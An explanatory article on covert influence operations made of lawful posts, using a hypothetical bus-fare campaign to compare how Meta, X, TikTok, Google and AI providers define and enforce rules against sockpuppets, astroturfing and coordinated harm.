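# Coordinated Influence Campaigns Made of Legitimate Speech: Where Platforms and AI Companies Draw the Line

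## Why some campaigns break no content rule

An influence operation is an organised effort to shape opinion or politics that hides its origin, sponsor or coordination. Governments, commercial firms and politicians run such operations, targeting people abroad or at home. Facebook had removed more than 150 of them in four years, according to its 2021 *Threat Report*.

Some operations spread forged documents or invented news. Platforms such as Facebook, X, TikTok and YouTube can remove that material under their content rules, which govern what a post may say. Other operations consist entirely of posts that any citizen would be free to write. In these operations, the deception is about who is writing, how many people are writing, or who is paying.

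### Two hundred posts about a bus fare

Suppose that a city council proposes to raise the bus fare by fifty cents, and that within a week 200 posts against the rise appear on a platform. All of them are lawful and all sound sincere. A typical one reads: "The 14 is the only bus that gets me to work by six. Fifty cents more each way is twenty dollars a month I don't have." Those 200 posts could have come about in four ways:

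- A: 200 residents write their own posts, and nobody has asked them to.
- B: A union sends a text to its members, and 200 of them post it from their own accounts.
- C: A public relations firm pays 200 people to post as themselves. None of them mentions the money.
- D: One operator (the person or organisation that runs an influence operation) controls 200 accounts with invented names and faces, and writes everything.

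A platform reviewer enforcing the content rules will leave up the post about the number 14 bus. It contains no threat or slur, its arithmetic is right, and the reviewer cannot contact the writer's employer. The writer may be a hospital cleaner, a union member, a paid poster who does take the 14, or somebody who has never seen the city, and the content rules support leaving the post up in every case. So in version D, the reviewer can make 200 correct decisions about posts and still miss the campaign.

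Reading all 200 side by side is of limited help. The only batch that looks mechanical is the union's, because its members pasted the same text. A reviewer who went by repetition would remove 200 real people who had agreed to say the same thing, and would miss an operator who varied the wording. Removing the union members would be a false positive, meaning that an ordinary user or genuine group is wrongly treated as part of an influence operation.

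The invented accounts in version D are sockpuppets, accounts with an invented identity whose owner also speaks through other accounts. The paid posters and the sockpuppets are both astroturfing, which means making a paid or centrally run campaign look like spontaneous public feeling. The union members are not astroturfing so long as nobody hides the union's part. They are coordinating, which means that several accounts are acting together by plan, but coordination alone can't be the offence, because unions, churches and parties exist largely to help people act together.

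### Actors, behavior, content

Much of the field uses terms from Camille François's *Actors, Behaviors, Content* (2019), which separates three parts of a campaign that a platform or regulator might object to. The actor is whoever is behind the campaign, and a manipulative actor knowingly conceals both identity and intent. Behavior covers techniques that make a few people look like many, such as bot armies, troll farms (offices of people who post under false names) and paid engagement. Content is what the posts say.

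François observed that American public debate focused on actors, technology companies on behavior, and governments mostly on content. She explains that governments prefer content because every user can read a post and form an opinion of it, whereas an outside observer can rarely tell who sent it or see the pattern across hundreds of accounts. Content is the easiest of the three to regulate, but for the bus-fare posts it is the least informative.

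Judged by behavior, the sockpuppets are clearly deceptive, since one person is posing as 200. The paid posters are harder to judge. François lists paid engagement among the deceptive techniques, yet each of these accounts belongs to a real person who posts under a real name and may believe every word. Whether the actor matters depends on who hired the firm. Most people would react differently to a passengers' charity, a rival transport company and a foreign government, even if the posts and payments were identical. The framework lists these considerations but does not rank them.

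It doesn't condemn anonymity either. A resident who posts under a false name because she works for the bus company is protecting herself, and François argued that a ban on pseudonyms would silence people like her but barely hinder a well-funded operator.

Real campaigns are seldom as free of rule-breaking content as the invented example. In March 2019 Facebook removed 200 pages, groups and accounts in the Philippines and said it had acted on behavior, because the people running them had used fake accounts to misrepresent themselves. Later analysis, which François cites, found hate speech in the same network, along with doctored photographs that put politicians in wheelchairs. Content rules could have caught only part of the network.

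In Brookings' *Adding a 'D' to the ABC disinformation framework*, Alexandre Alaphilippe, who directs the research organisation EU DisinfoLab, proposed a fourth letter, for distribution. He argued that the framework leaves out how a platform's design spreads material through its recommendations, advertising tools and network structure. He cited a French white supremacist group whose pages Facebook's recommendation algorithm had promoted, helping it towards nearly half a million followers. Pamment's *Crafting an EU Disinformation Framework* added degree and effect to the original three. These additions help in judging how much a campaign matters, but not in telling the residents from the sockpuppets, because a ranking system can spread a genuine protest as far as a fake one.

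### The 2016 posts and Facebook's new term

Platforms had removed spam and fake accounts for years, but before the 2016 US election they generally had no clear policy against covert political campaigns and no team in charge of stopping them, according to François and douek (2021), *The Accidental Origins, Underappreciated Limits, and Enduring Promises of Platform Transparency Reporting*. This changed because of the Internet Research Agency, a company in St. Petersburg that was financed by the businessman Yevgeniy Prigozhin and whose employees posed online as Americans.

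Advertisements were a small part of the agency's work, although early press coverage focused on them. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* reports that the agency spent about $100,000 on advertising over two years, while its operating costs were roughly $1.25 million a month, a budget that also paid for operations inside Russia and elsewhere. The agency published over 61,500 unpaid posts on Facebook, 116,000 on Instagram and 10.4 million on Twitter (now X), although only about 6 million of the tweets were original.

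Much of this output had no political content. Ludmila Savchuk, who worked at the agency, said each shift had a quota of five political posts, ten nonpolitical posts and 150 to 200 comments on colleagues' posts. Another former employee recalled writing "ordinary posts" about making cakes or favourite music, with an occasional political remark. The ordinary posts made the persona believable, so that the remark would seem to come from someone the reader already knew.

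In *The Tactics & Tropes of the Internet Research Agency*, DiResta, Shaffer and colleagues analysed the posts that platforms had given the Senate committee and found a similar mixture on the agency's American pages. These pages addressed Texans, Black Americans, Christians, veterans and others. Most posts on a given page simply reinforced the group's sense of fellowship, with political posts and attacks on other groups in between. Some posts were objectionable in themselves, such as those giving false instructions for voting by text message. These would break a rule against misleading voters no matter who wrote them, but a post celebrating Texas would not.

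When Facebook gave Congress more than 3,000 of the agency's advertisements, Elliot Schrage, then its vice president of policy and communications, publicly addressed whether they would have broken the rules if Americans had bought them. Schrage (2017) conceded in *Hard Questions* that most could have stayed up if authentic individuals had run them, and said Facebook would also have taken down a "coordinated, inauthentic operation" by Americans. So Facebook's objection had to rest on something other than the ads' content.

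In *Information Operations and Facebook*, Weedon, Nuland and Stamos (2017) described "false amplification" as coordinated activity by inauthentic accounts meant to manipulate political discussion. Facebook's security staff looked for it by examining the accounts and their behavior, not what they published. In April 2018, Facebook removed 138 pages and 135 Facebook and Instagram accounts solely because the Internet Research Agency controlled them, according to *Authenticity Matters* by Stamos, then the company's chief security officer. Some of those pages had promoted Russian culture and tourism.

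A rule aimed at a named actor works only when the company can identify that actor. In July 2018, Facebook could not identify who was behind 32 pages and accounts its staff had found. The owners had hidden their network addresses, used internet phone services and paid third parties to buy their advertisements. A known agency account had been an administrator of one of the pages, "Resisters", for seven minutes. Stamos judged that this and the other traces were not enough for attribution, the judgment of who is behind a group of accounts. Facebook (2018) still removed them for "coordinated inauthentic behavior", which it explained as creating networks of accounts to mislead others about who they are or what they are doing. Meta's rules have since given the term a more exact meaning, but in 2018 it allowed Facebook to act without knowing who ran the accounts.

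The same case was an early sign that action against a campaign can also disrupt legitimate organising. The people behind "Resisters" had created an event page for a protest against a far-right rally in Washington and persuaded the administrators of five genuine pages to co-host it. More than 600 users had said they would attend. Facebook disabled the event, although the cause and most of its supporters were genuine, and contacted the five administrators, who had been organising in good faith.

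By December 2018, Gleicher (2018), who led Facebook's enforcement in this area, could list five such announcements, one of which covered 559 pages and 251 accounts. Twitter and Google adopted similar rules under other names. François and douek point out that all these rules apply to networks and clusters. A cluster is a group of accounts that investigators judge to be linked because facts about their origin or conduct match. The usual sanction is a takedown, which removes the whole cluster at once, so a mistake about the cluster affects everyone in it.

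### What AI changes

Version D used to need a large staff. The Internet Research Agency had an estimated 400 employees in 2015, who worked twelve-hour shifts and were fined if they missed their quotas or recycled old posts. Weedon and colleagues noted that people rather than automated programs ran most of the false amplification they saw on Facebook, because the work called for language skills and a basic grasp of local politics. A general AI model supplies both. One operator can now ask it for 200 complaints about a bus fare, each in the voice of a different person, such as a retired driver or a student, and no two need to share a sentence.

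Model providers, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that offer general AI models, may be able to spot a campaign before a platform does. In June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts, probably Chinese in origin, whose users wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese and asked for social media posts in the voices of Americans from varied backgrounds. The posts attacked the building of data centers, and some argued that data centers were raising electricity bills for average families, according to OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026). Many Americans independently make the same argument. OpenAI described the debate as legitimate and objected, in its *June 2026 Threat Report*, that the operators had hidden their identities and motives. The case resembles version D, but concerns electricity bills instead of bus fares. OpenAI also had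 a stake in the debate because it depends on data centers.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists influence operations among seven areas of misuse. WDBO reported that in nine cases, groups had created hundreds of social media accounts that looked like ordinary people's and used them to push a single political view over a week. Anthropic argues for acting at this stage because it may notice a campaign "while the operation is still being built".

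An AI provider, however, has only partial information. Its staff can see that somebody asked for posts in 200 voices but may never learn whether the posts went up, or under whose names. A novelist or a union officer drafting sample letters for members to adapt might make a similar request. A platform's staff can see the accounts and posting times but not the instructions behind the posts.

### Where the positions part

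Much of the disagreement is about which fact in the bus-fare example should trigger action. A rule against deception about who is speaking covers the sockpuppets but may not cover the paid posters, since they are who they claim to be. People who think the public has a right to know about the payments will find that rule too narrow. Others would first consider the harm a campaign does, and might act against a large fake protest about an election but not a small one about bus fares.

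None of these lines is sharp. The legal scholar evelyn douek, quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *What Does “Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior” Actually Mean?*, argued in Slate that coordination and authenticity are "matters of degree" and that all sorts of actors will exploit the ambiguity. A union that asks its members not to mention the union, for example, has moved some way from version B towards version C. AI agents may blur the line on coordination further. In Orlando's 2025 simulations, summarised in the research overview *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior*, agents that merely knew who their teammates were produced patterns nearly identical to those of agents that had deliberated together.

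The rest depends on evidence. A rule against sockpuppets works only as well as platforms can tell 200 sockpuppets from 200 union members, and account-level signals, such as creation dates, network addresses and posting times, may or may not be enough for that. How much error is tolerable depends partly on how much these campaigns achieve. If version D changes few minds, silencing a real union to stop it does more harm than good. The companies hold most of the evidence on both points, and it remains in dispute whether a union that lost its 200 accounts could get anyone outside the platform to review the decision.

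## Drawing the line at deception about who is speaking

In the bus-fare example, most large platforms would act against version D only because its 200 people do not exist. On this view, the only offence is lying about who is speaking.

Facebook moved this kind of deception into its own section of the rules in October 2019. Gleicher explained why in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms*, arguing that most of what manipulation campaigns share is not provably false and would be "acceptable political discourse if shared by authentic audiences". Facebook would therefore judge accounts by how they behaved, not by what they said or who was behind them. Who was behind them still mattered, however, because the same announcement set heavier penalties for foreign and government operators.

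### Why platforms prefer this line

A reviewer who doesn't have to judge the message can apply the same rule to both sides of an election. Google's *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026) reports that the company removed 13 YouTube channels linked to Argentina that supported a candidate in Colombia's presidential election, and 110 linked to Chile that attacked one candidate in that election and supported another. Google also removed 105 channels that criticised a Hungarian party, 28 that supported one, and 21 Korean-language channels that had both praised and criticised the South Korean government. The bulletin is Google's own account and doesn't name the parties, so it shows that Google removed channels on several sides but not that it looked equally hard at each.

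Under this rule, the company also doesn't have to decide what is true, an advantage that EU DisinfoLab (2021) saw in Gleicher's early definition of coordinated inauthentic behavior, or CIB. A reviewer can check that fifty cents more each way comes to twenty dollars a month for someone who works twenty days, but political campaigns consist largely of statements nobody can check, such as "the council doesn't care about us".

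Some evidence suggests that a platform relying on rules about false statements would miss much of this activity. EU DisinfoLab's *Regulatory Challenges & Gaps in Addressing Systemic Platform Abuse* (2025) compared twelve incidents around elections in Germany, Poland, Moldova and the Czech Republic with the rules of the platforms that hosted them. Few involved invented facts, and most spread pro-Russian or anti-EU opinion. Only one, in which a network circulated fabricated terrorist threats on X, clearly broke a platform's civic integrity policy. X's policy exempts inaccurate statements about candidates, and YouTube's election rule covers only matters such as voter suppression and false claims about a candidate's eligibility.

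EU DisinfoLab most often found violations of authenticity rules, through impersonated news outlets, bots and fake accounts. The twelve incidents came from one monitoring project, so they can't show how common these violations are in campaigns generally, and some were described too thinly for a firm judgment. EU DisinfoLab also found that platforms enforced their authenticity rules slowly and inconsistently, even against campaigns they already knew about.

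Drawing the line at deception lets people who organise openly work together without being penalised for it. Shannon McGregor, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, has described coordinated posting by supporters as routine campaign practice, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior*. The same article gives Facebook's reason for limiting violations to cases that involve fake accounts. Operators recycle genuine posts to build an audience, and genuine users unwittingly repost operators' memes, so a rule based on content would penalise the wrong people.

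Rogers and Righetti (2025), in *Coordinated inauthentic behaviour on Facebook*, ran into the same difficulty from outside the company. They looked for Facebook pages and groups that repeatedly posted the same links within sixty seconds of each other, and kept the 743 most tightly coordinated, which formed 19 networks. A Czech influence operation run through anonymous pages showed the same pattern as groups of media outlets sharing their own news stories, and the researchers could tell them apart only by looking at who was sharing the links.

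### Meta's definition and its revisions

Meta has published the most detailed version of the rule and has rewritten it several times. Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior*, the policy page with the current text, also preserves the earlier ones. Until October 2019 the ban was part of a broader section on misrepresentation. The new section defined inauthentic behavior as the use of accounts, Pages, groups or events to mislead people, or Facebook itself, about any of these:

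- the identity, purpose or origin of whoever the account represented
- the popularity of content or accounts
- the purpose of an audience or community
- the source or origin of content

Using them to evade enforcement also counted. CIB was the more serious form, in which multiple accounts or Pages were "working in concert" to deceive in these ways and fake accounts were central to the operation. If the network acted for a foreign or government actor, Facebook called it foreign or government interference. The 2019 definition of CIB did not require a political aim or any particular skill.

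According to Rogers and Righetti, Meta's emphasis changed again in 2022, when it began describing the people behind CIB as "adversarial threat actors" who used fake accounts to influence public debate. In 2018 it had referred more generally to people or organisations. At first the new wording appeared only in the policy's introduction, and the definition stayed the same.

A later revision also changed the definition. Inauthentic accounts still had to be central to the operation, but the definition now also required that operators use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic, use a variety of techniques to pursue strategic objectives, and primarily seek to manipulate public debate. A network of fake accounts selling weight-loss pills would not meet the last condition, however well disguised. Meta also separated government interference from foreign interference and named the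 lesser deceptions. "Inauthentic distribution", for instance, meant using a connected network to spread content and mislead people about its popularity, while "inauthentic engagement" meant using one to deliver large amounts of fake engagement.

Meta's current text drops the conditions about varied techniques and public debate. It defines CIB as a "particularly sophisticated" form of inauthentic behavior in which false identities are central and operators use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic. Under this definition, the pill sellers could qualify again. Meta has also replaced "inauthentic accounts" with "false identities", which shifts the focus of the offence from the account to the invented person.

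Meanwhile, Meta has narrowed the underlying offence. It still forbids using inauthentic accounts, Pages or groups to deceive people about the identity or origin of an audience or of the entity they represent, to evade enforcement, or to misuse its reporting tools against others. The text no longer includes deception about popularity, about purpose, or about who owns or controls an account or Page. Meta has also removed the list of named techniques and the clause on government interference.

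Other Meta policies still cover part of this. Meta bars advertisers from using inauthentic accounts to deceive people about the origin, popularity or purpose of their content. Its feed guidelines have covered artificially boosted sharing. Fake engagement would also fit under Meta's separate spam standard, but the change log doesn't list a new location for the deleted clauses.

Even with the government clause deleted, a ministry that runs sockpuppets against its own citizens still meets the definition of CIB, but the policy no longer singles out such operations for stricter treatment. In 2019 Gleicher classed them with foreign operations as "particularly egregious", because they could combine deception with the power of a state. Facebook promised to remove everything on its platforms connected to the people and organisations responsible, and to announce the removal at once. The current policy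 still lists foreign interference as a named offence but has no equivalent for a government operating at home.

One remaining clause does not concern false identity. Meta bars governments that have imposed sustained blocks on social media from using their official departments, agencies and embassies to deny violence during an unlawful attack on another state's territory. A foreign ministry that posts such a denial is open about who is speaking, so Meta is judging the actor and the message, even though it describes the policy as applying regardless of content or ideology.

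Rogers and Righetti argue that Meta's narrowing has let networks stay online that Facebook would once have removed. Their main example is the Daily Wire, an American conservative media company. A 2019 press investigation accused it of running Facebook Pages that promoted only its articles without disclosing the connection. In their 2024 data, Rogers and Righetti found a similar network of Pages with grassroots-sounding names that all shared the company's posts.

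They criticize the 2022 wording, and Meta's latest revision partly reverses the trend for CIB. For Pages like these, the revision goes further in the direction they object to, because it no longer mentions ownership or control. But the definition was probably not the only thing keeping the network online, since it was still operating five years after the press exposed it, including years when Meta's wording was broader.

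### Two offences, several penalties

Coordination now does little to distinguish coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB) from ordinary inauthentic behavior, which Meta already describes as the work of a network of inauthentic accounts or Pages controlled by the same person or people. Meta treats an operation as CIB when it is sophisticated, meaning that false identities are central to it and the operators take active steps to hide or to pass as genuine.

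The difference affects the penalty. In 2019 Gleicher described spam and fake engagement for profit as typical of the lesser offence, and listed responses ranging from warnings and temporary restrictions to removal. In a domestic CIB case, Facebook would remove every account, Page and group directly involved, including authentic ones, even though the rule targets false identities. An organisation that existed mainly to run manipulation campaigns would face a permanent ban.

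Meta rarely uses the CIB label. Its *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* report for the second half of 2025 records the removal of one CIB network aimed at countries in the European Economic Area. Worldwide, Meta acted against 692 million fake Facebook accounts in the third quarter of that year and 1.1 billion in the fourth. These figures aren't directly comparable, since the first counts networks aimed at Europe and the others count accounts everywhere, but Meta clearly does almost all of its work against fake accounts outside the CIB rule.

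Under the current text, when an operator has created, co-opted, targeted or come to control a genuine community, Meta may remove the violators and let uninvolved people and communities stay. That would have been useful in 2018, when the five genuine pages that had agreed to co-host a protest with "Resisters" lost their event. But "may" does not oblige Meta to do this, and the outcome depends heavily on who counts as uninvolved. A union whose Facebook group had acquired three sockpuppet administrators would presumably keep the group, but the outcome would be harder to predict if the three had written most of its posts.

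Meta can also leave posts up but show them to fewer people. An older version of its feed guidelines applies this to posts by people or Pages that artificially boost views or engagement. Meta's examples include coordinated distribution of the same content "at high rates across multiple, seemingly disparate entities" and creating many apparently independent Pages to share it. Using fake accounts is one way to break this rule, but real organisations that pretend to be unconnected can break it too. The Daily Wire Pages fit this description fairly well.

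Meta justifies demotion partly by saying it wants the feed to represent the whole community and not just individuals who share excessively. Because this reason doesn't depend on deception, demotion is easier to justify in doubtful cases, where removing the accounts would treat their owners as impostors. Demotion may also be harder to contest, because the owners see a smaller audience and have no deleted post to point to.

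### The rules of X, TikTok and Google

X's *Authenticity* (2025) requires accounts to be "legitimate, genuine and transparent as to their source, identity, and popularity". A single account can break this rule. X forbids manufactured identities used for disruptive or deceptive behavior, and gives stolen or AI-generated profile photographs as examples. It doesn't require real names, and one person may run up to ten accounts for different purposes. The resident who posts under a false name because she works for the bus company is therefore within X's rules. Her position is weaker on Facebook because Meta's *Authentic Identity Representation* requires one account in the name a person goes by in everyday life, although Facebook also offers additional profiles.

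X prohibits running several accounts that post substantially similar content or boost the same posts. If an operator used an AI model to vary the wording, X would have to rely on its ban on fake personas. X expressly allows people to coordinate "authentically" for or against a cause. It still prohibits deception about popularity, which Meta dropped from its main rule, and forbids paying others to inflate likes, replies, reposts or follows.

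X uses the idea of authenticity more loosely than Meta does. Its authenticity policy also covers doctored or misleadingly presented media that could cause widespread confusion on public issues, and a named user with a single account can break that part. To enforce it, X has to judge whether a video misleads, which an identity rule doesn't require. The policy is this broad because X merged its older policies on deceptive identities, platform manipulation and manipulated media. According to X's *California Terms of Service Report*, the merger changed none of the existing language.

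TikTok bans deceptive behavior. Pegum (2024), writing as TikTok's head of product for authenticity and transparency, explained the ban in *How TikTok counters deceptive behaviour* during Romania's presidential elections. TikTok prohibited attempts to undermine the platform's integrity, mislead people or manipulate its systems, from spam and impersonation to covert influence operations. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, reports in *Fake Engagement and Deceptive Behavior Prohibition* that TikTok also bans the trade in services that artificially boost engagement. The current guidelines took effect on 24 September 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Influence Operations Prohibition*.

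TikTok, like X, has had both identity rules and a rule about content. TikTok's *Integrity and Authenticity* (2023) opened with a ban on false or misleading content that may cause significant harm, "regardless of intent". A user who sincerely believes a harmful falsehood can break that rule by posting it, whereas covert influence operations are always deliberate.

Google (2018) announced a ban on coordinated activity in which advertisers misrepresent or conceal their country of origin while targeting users in another country. In September 2020 Google extended its policy to anyone who coordinates with other sites or accounts while hiding or misrepresenting their identity "or other material details", if the content concerns politics, social issues or matters of public concern. Google's *Coordinated deceptive practices* now contains both prohibitions, and its *Deceptive practices* applies them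 to publishers, the sites on which Google's ads appear.

These clauses are broader than Meta's in that an advertiser can break them just by concealing an identity, without claiming a false one. But they apply only to certain subjects, so Google's reviewers have to look at what an ad is about, though not at which side it takes.

Google reports removing "coordinated influence operations" from YouTube, but its bulletin does not define the term. Many entries name no country or sponsor, so Google apparently removes some networks without publicly attributing them. Rogers and Righetti, drawing on work by EU DisinfoLab, conclude that Google, YouTube and X describe coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB) much less fully than Meta does.

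| Rule | What must be false or hidden | Are many accounts needed? | Does intent count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, inauthentic behavior | Identity or origin of an audience or of the entity behind the accounts, unless the aim is to evade enforcement or misuse reporting | Yes, a network under common control | Yes, the aim must be to deceive or to evade enforcement |
| Meta, CIB | Identity, as a central part of the operation | Yes | Yes, and operators must also use adversarial methods |
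| X, fake personas | The identity shown in the profile | No | Yes, the use must be disruptive or deceptive |
| X, multiple accounts | The accounts' independence or the popularity of content | Yes | Sometimes; posting near-identical content from several accounts is enough |
| TikTok, deceptive behavior | Anything that misleads users or manipulates TikTok's systems | No, one impersonator is enough | Yes, since the ban is on "attempts" to mislead |
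| Google ads, coordination | Identity or other material details | Yes, at least two sites or accounts | Concealment is enough |
| Google ads, country of origin | Country or other material details | No | Concealment is enough |

When a rule depends on intent, the platform has to infer it. A stolen profile photograph is good evidence that somebody meant to deceive, but a missing one is not.

### The four bus-fare cases

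The residents in version A break none of these rules. Neither do the union members in version B, who speak as themselves, although any who repeatedly pasted the union's text could break X's rule against duplicate posts.

In version D the operator breaks the rules of every platform. Each sockpuppet also violates Facebook's requirement to use an everyday name, so Meta could remove the accounts one at a time without proving that they form a network. Whether the network counts as CIB depends on the effort behind it. Two hundred blank profiles created in one afternoon would probably not qualify, but the same number with photographs, histories and separate network addresses probably would.

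Version C is the hard case because every name is real, and readers are mistaken only about why so many people began writing in the same week. In 2019 Facebook could have argued that the posts misled people about the "source or origin of content", since the public relations firm had ordered them. It could not have called the campaign CIB, because there were no fake accounts. Meta has since removed that phrase from its rule, and the remaining text applies to inauthentic accounts, while the accounts in Version C are authentic.

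X's ban on paid inflation would apply if the firm bought replies to a councillor's posts, but apparently not if it bought original posts. Google's phrase "other material details" might cover an undisclosed client, but only in advertising and on publishers' sites.

A defender of the identity rule can accept this result. The fare increase has 200 named opponents whom anyone can question, and a platform that removed them would be silencing real people because of who paid them. That defence is stronger if the posters already held the opinion than if the firm supplied it along with the money. The objection that authenticity is a matter of degree has most force in the second case. In 2021 Facebook extended its rules beyond fake accounts with a separate policy for harmful networks of real ones.

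## Drawing the line at the sponsor or at the harm

That policy responded to critics of the identity rule, who argued that organised groups of real people can do as much damage as sockpuppets. Other critics care less about the damage than about who is behind a campaign, especially when it is a foreign state. Both groups would act against some campaigns in which everyone uses their real name, and would leave some fake accounts alone.

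### Organised harm by real people

According to Hybrid CoE (2021), a European research centre in Helsinki, the new digital threats to the 2020 US presidential election came from domestic users spreading disinformation about a stolen vote rather than from a large foreign operation. Platforms could not use a ban on false identities against the users who were honest about who they were.

In September 2021 Facebook announced a policy on "coordinated social harm". Gleicher (2021), in *Removing New Types of Harmful Networks*, described networks of "primarily authentic users" who organise to break Facebook's rules systematically and cause harm on or off the platform. He argued that when a tightly organised network amplifies its members' violations, its potential harm far exceeds that of any single post or account. Facebook would therefore act against the core of the network by disabling its accounts,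 Pages and groups or showing them to fewer people.

Facebook used the policy the same day against people associated with Querdenken ("lateral thinking"), a German movement opposed to COVID-19 restrictions. It deleted nearly 150 accounts, Pages and groups and blocked users from sharing the network's websites, according to DW's *Facebook deletes accounts of German anti-lockdown group* (2021). Gleicher said the network had used authentic and duplicate accounts to post health misinformation, hate speech and incitement, and had typically portrayed violence as the way to overturn the restrictions. Press reports had linked the group to attacks on journalists, police and medical staff. Facebook had repeatedly removed individual posts before it removed the network, and it left other Querdenken material up.

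Facebook already prohibited many of the activities the policy covered, as The Daily Beast pointed out. The policy changed the target of the penalty. In the University of Michigan School of Information's *Lampe lauds Facebook’s removal of misinformation account network* (2021), Cliff Lampe, a professor of information, explained the appeal of this change by comparing Facebook's earlier efforts to squashing cockroaches, because there are always more.

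The policy requires repeated violations of the content rules, so it doesn't cover a campaign made of legitimate speech. None of the four versions of the bus-fare campaign would meet Gleicher's definition, not even the one with 200 sockpuppets, because every post follows the rules. The union would be at risk only if its members worked together to break the rules, for example by repeatedly posting a councillor's home address. Facebook could then remove the posts and also the accounts and groups at the core of the effort.

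### Brigading and mass reporting

Some harms arise only when many people act at once. SpaceDaily's report on the 2021 announcement described brigading as ganging up on an account to flood it with comments or complaints. Mass reporting is a form of brigading in which many people report the same account in the hope that the platform will wrongly remove it. One comment asking a councillor to vote against the fare increase is ordinary politics, but five thousand in an hour may drive her off the platform, even if all of them are polite.

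Culliford (2021) reported for Reuters that Facebook's security teams planned to shut down entire coordinated groups of real users who caused harm in these ways. In October 2021 Facebook also said it would remove coordinated mass harassment of people at heightened risk, such as government dissidents, even when no single message broke its rules. That December the company, by then renamed Meta, said it had removed a brigading network run by an anti-vaccination movement in Italy and France, and a network in Vietnam that had filed mass complaints against government critics.

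Meta's current rule on inauthentic behavior keeps only one part of this, the ban on misusing reporting tools through inauthentic accounts, Pages or groups. That ban wouldn't cover 200 real union members who reported the bus company's Page until it disappeared. Meta might still act under its harassment rules or the 2021 policy, but Gleicher introduced that policy as a set of enforcement protocols, so outsiders can't track changes to it as they can with the published wording on CIB.

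### Operators among sincere activists

Research on how campaigns grow poses a stronger challenge to the identity rule. Starbird, Arif and Wilson (2019), in *Disinformation as Collaborative Work*, examined three operations and found paid operators mixed in with people who sincerely held the views being spread.

In one study of the Internet Research Agency, about 300 accounts posing as Black activists or white conservatives received 85 percent of all retweets of the agency's English-language accounts. The agency did not start either movement. Its first tweets about Black Lives Matter appeared some 18 months after that movement began, and on the right it used the hashtag of the Patriotic Journalist Network, an American group whose members already coordinated and partly automated their tweets. The identity rule suits this case well because taking down the agency's accounts could remove the operator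 while leaving both movements in place.

Drawing the line at the sponsor works much less well for the campaign against the White Helmets, volunteers who rescue victims of air strikes in rebel-held parts of Syria. Their opponents accused them of terrorism and of staging chemical attacks. On Twitter, hostile accounts outnumbered supportive ones by about 40 percent and produced roughly three times as much material. Most of the core accounts appeared to belong to real activists, many of whom came from anti-war or pro-Palestinian causes. A few prominent ones seemed to be agents of foreign governments or of groups such as Hezbollah, though the researchers found it very difficult to tell them from the activists. A platform that identified and removed every impostor would still have left most of the campaign running.

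The third study concerned conspiracy theories about shootings and other crises, which had become largely self-sustaining. Starbird and colleagues concluded from the three studies that rules based only on coordination and inauthenticity may fail once an operation has taken root. They suggested that platforms could judge a campaign by its strategic intent. A platform could then act on a post because it belonged to a campaign designed to mislead, even if the post was true and the account sincere.

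They conceded that platforms would then be removing or hiding posts by sincere activists, which would conflict with free speech and with the aim of giving oppressed groups a place to organise. Their account of their own work suggests another problem. When an operation amplified progressive messages that team members agreed with, they began to doubt whether it was problematic, or an operation at all. Platform reviewers also have political views, and usually have less than a year for each campaign.

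### Manipulation instead of inauthenticity

Recent critics argue that platforms have defined the problem to suit themselves. In *The discursive function of Meta's Newsroom* (2025), Hurcombe and colleagues analysed 181 Meta announcements from January 2016 to February 2021. Inauthenticity was a central theme, especially in posts about disinformation, which directed attention to outside bad actors. Meta said little in the announcements about verified, highly partisan accounts with large audiences, or about the role of Facebook Groups in spreading anti-vaccine and election-fraud claims. Its vocabulary also spread into the EU's 2022 code of practice on disinformation and the Australian counterpart.

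Meta's announcements show what it chose to emphasise, which may differ from what its staff enforced. The study also ends seven months before Facebook introduced its social-harm policy and publicly acknowledged that authentic users could be the problem. It still helps explain why regulators came to use a category that a regulated company had devised.

As a replacement, Thiele, Milzner and colleagues (2025) proposed the concept of coordinated social media manipulation in *Attributing coordinated social media manipulation*. They define it as the orchestrated activity of multiple accounts "to increase content visibility and deceive audiences". The deception need not concern anyone's identity, which matters on platforms where pseudonyms are normal and a false name is little evidence of intent.

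Their definition covers the paid posters in version C, because they hide the firm's role, and the sockpuppets in version D. It leaves out the residents and the openly organised union members.

Applying it is harder. Detection programs usually look for accounts that repeatedly share similar content at the same time, and the Weizenbaum Institute's *Are we being manipulated?* (2026) acknowledges that such patterns don't prove manipulative intent.

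Thiele and colleagues therefore try to infer something about a campaign's hidden sponsor from its visible features. Having screened 515 articles and kept 62 empirical studies, they identified three features to look for: scale, the elaborateness of the content, and disguise. *Attributing coordinated social media manipulation* includes a formula for the sponsor's expected benefit from a given campaign:

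EU = pW × UW − (1 − pW) × CF − pD × pP × CP − C

Here pW is the chance of success, UW the value of success and CF the cost of failure. pD is the chance of detection, pP the chance of punishment after detection and CP the cost of that punishment. C is the cost of the campaign itself. Disguise lowers pD but raises C, so it is worthwhile only if punishment would hurt.

Suppose better disguise costs 10 units and cuts the chance of detection from 50 to 10 percent, and that detection leads to punishment 40 percent of the time. A ministry that would lose 100 units if punished saves 16 in expected punishment and buys the disguise, while a local firm that would lose 10 saves only 1.6 and doesn't. An investigator who finds careful disguise can therefore guess that the sponsor had much to lose.

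The guess becomes less reliable as disguise becomes cheaper. If an AI model could supply 200 convincing personas for one unit, the local firm would buy them too. The researchers' theory of sponsors is also still a set of hypotheses. They illustrate it with known cases but have not yet tested it on campaigns whose sponsors they had to identify themselves.

### Protest movements under a harm rule

The main objection to the harm test is that a company that can punish real people for organising can punish any movement it considers dangerous. Querdenken was itself a protest movement, and Facebook removed part of it days before a German federal election. The Nation Thailand's *Facebook announces new policy against coordinated social harm* (2021) noted that the policy might lower the bar for bans. The Verfassungsblog post *Facebook suspends accounts of German Covid-19-deniers* (2021) treated it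 as certain that the accounts had spread misinformation, but objected that the removal had no legal basis beyond Facebook's own standards.

David Agranovich, Facebook's director of threat disruption, acknowledged the risk when he announced the policy, saying the company had to distinguish adversarial networks from people who "organically come together to organize for social change". Facebook defended itself by saying it had acted on repeated violations by a core group and hadn't banned the movement's views.

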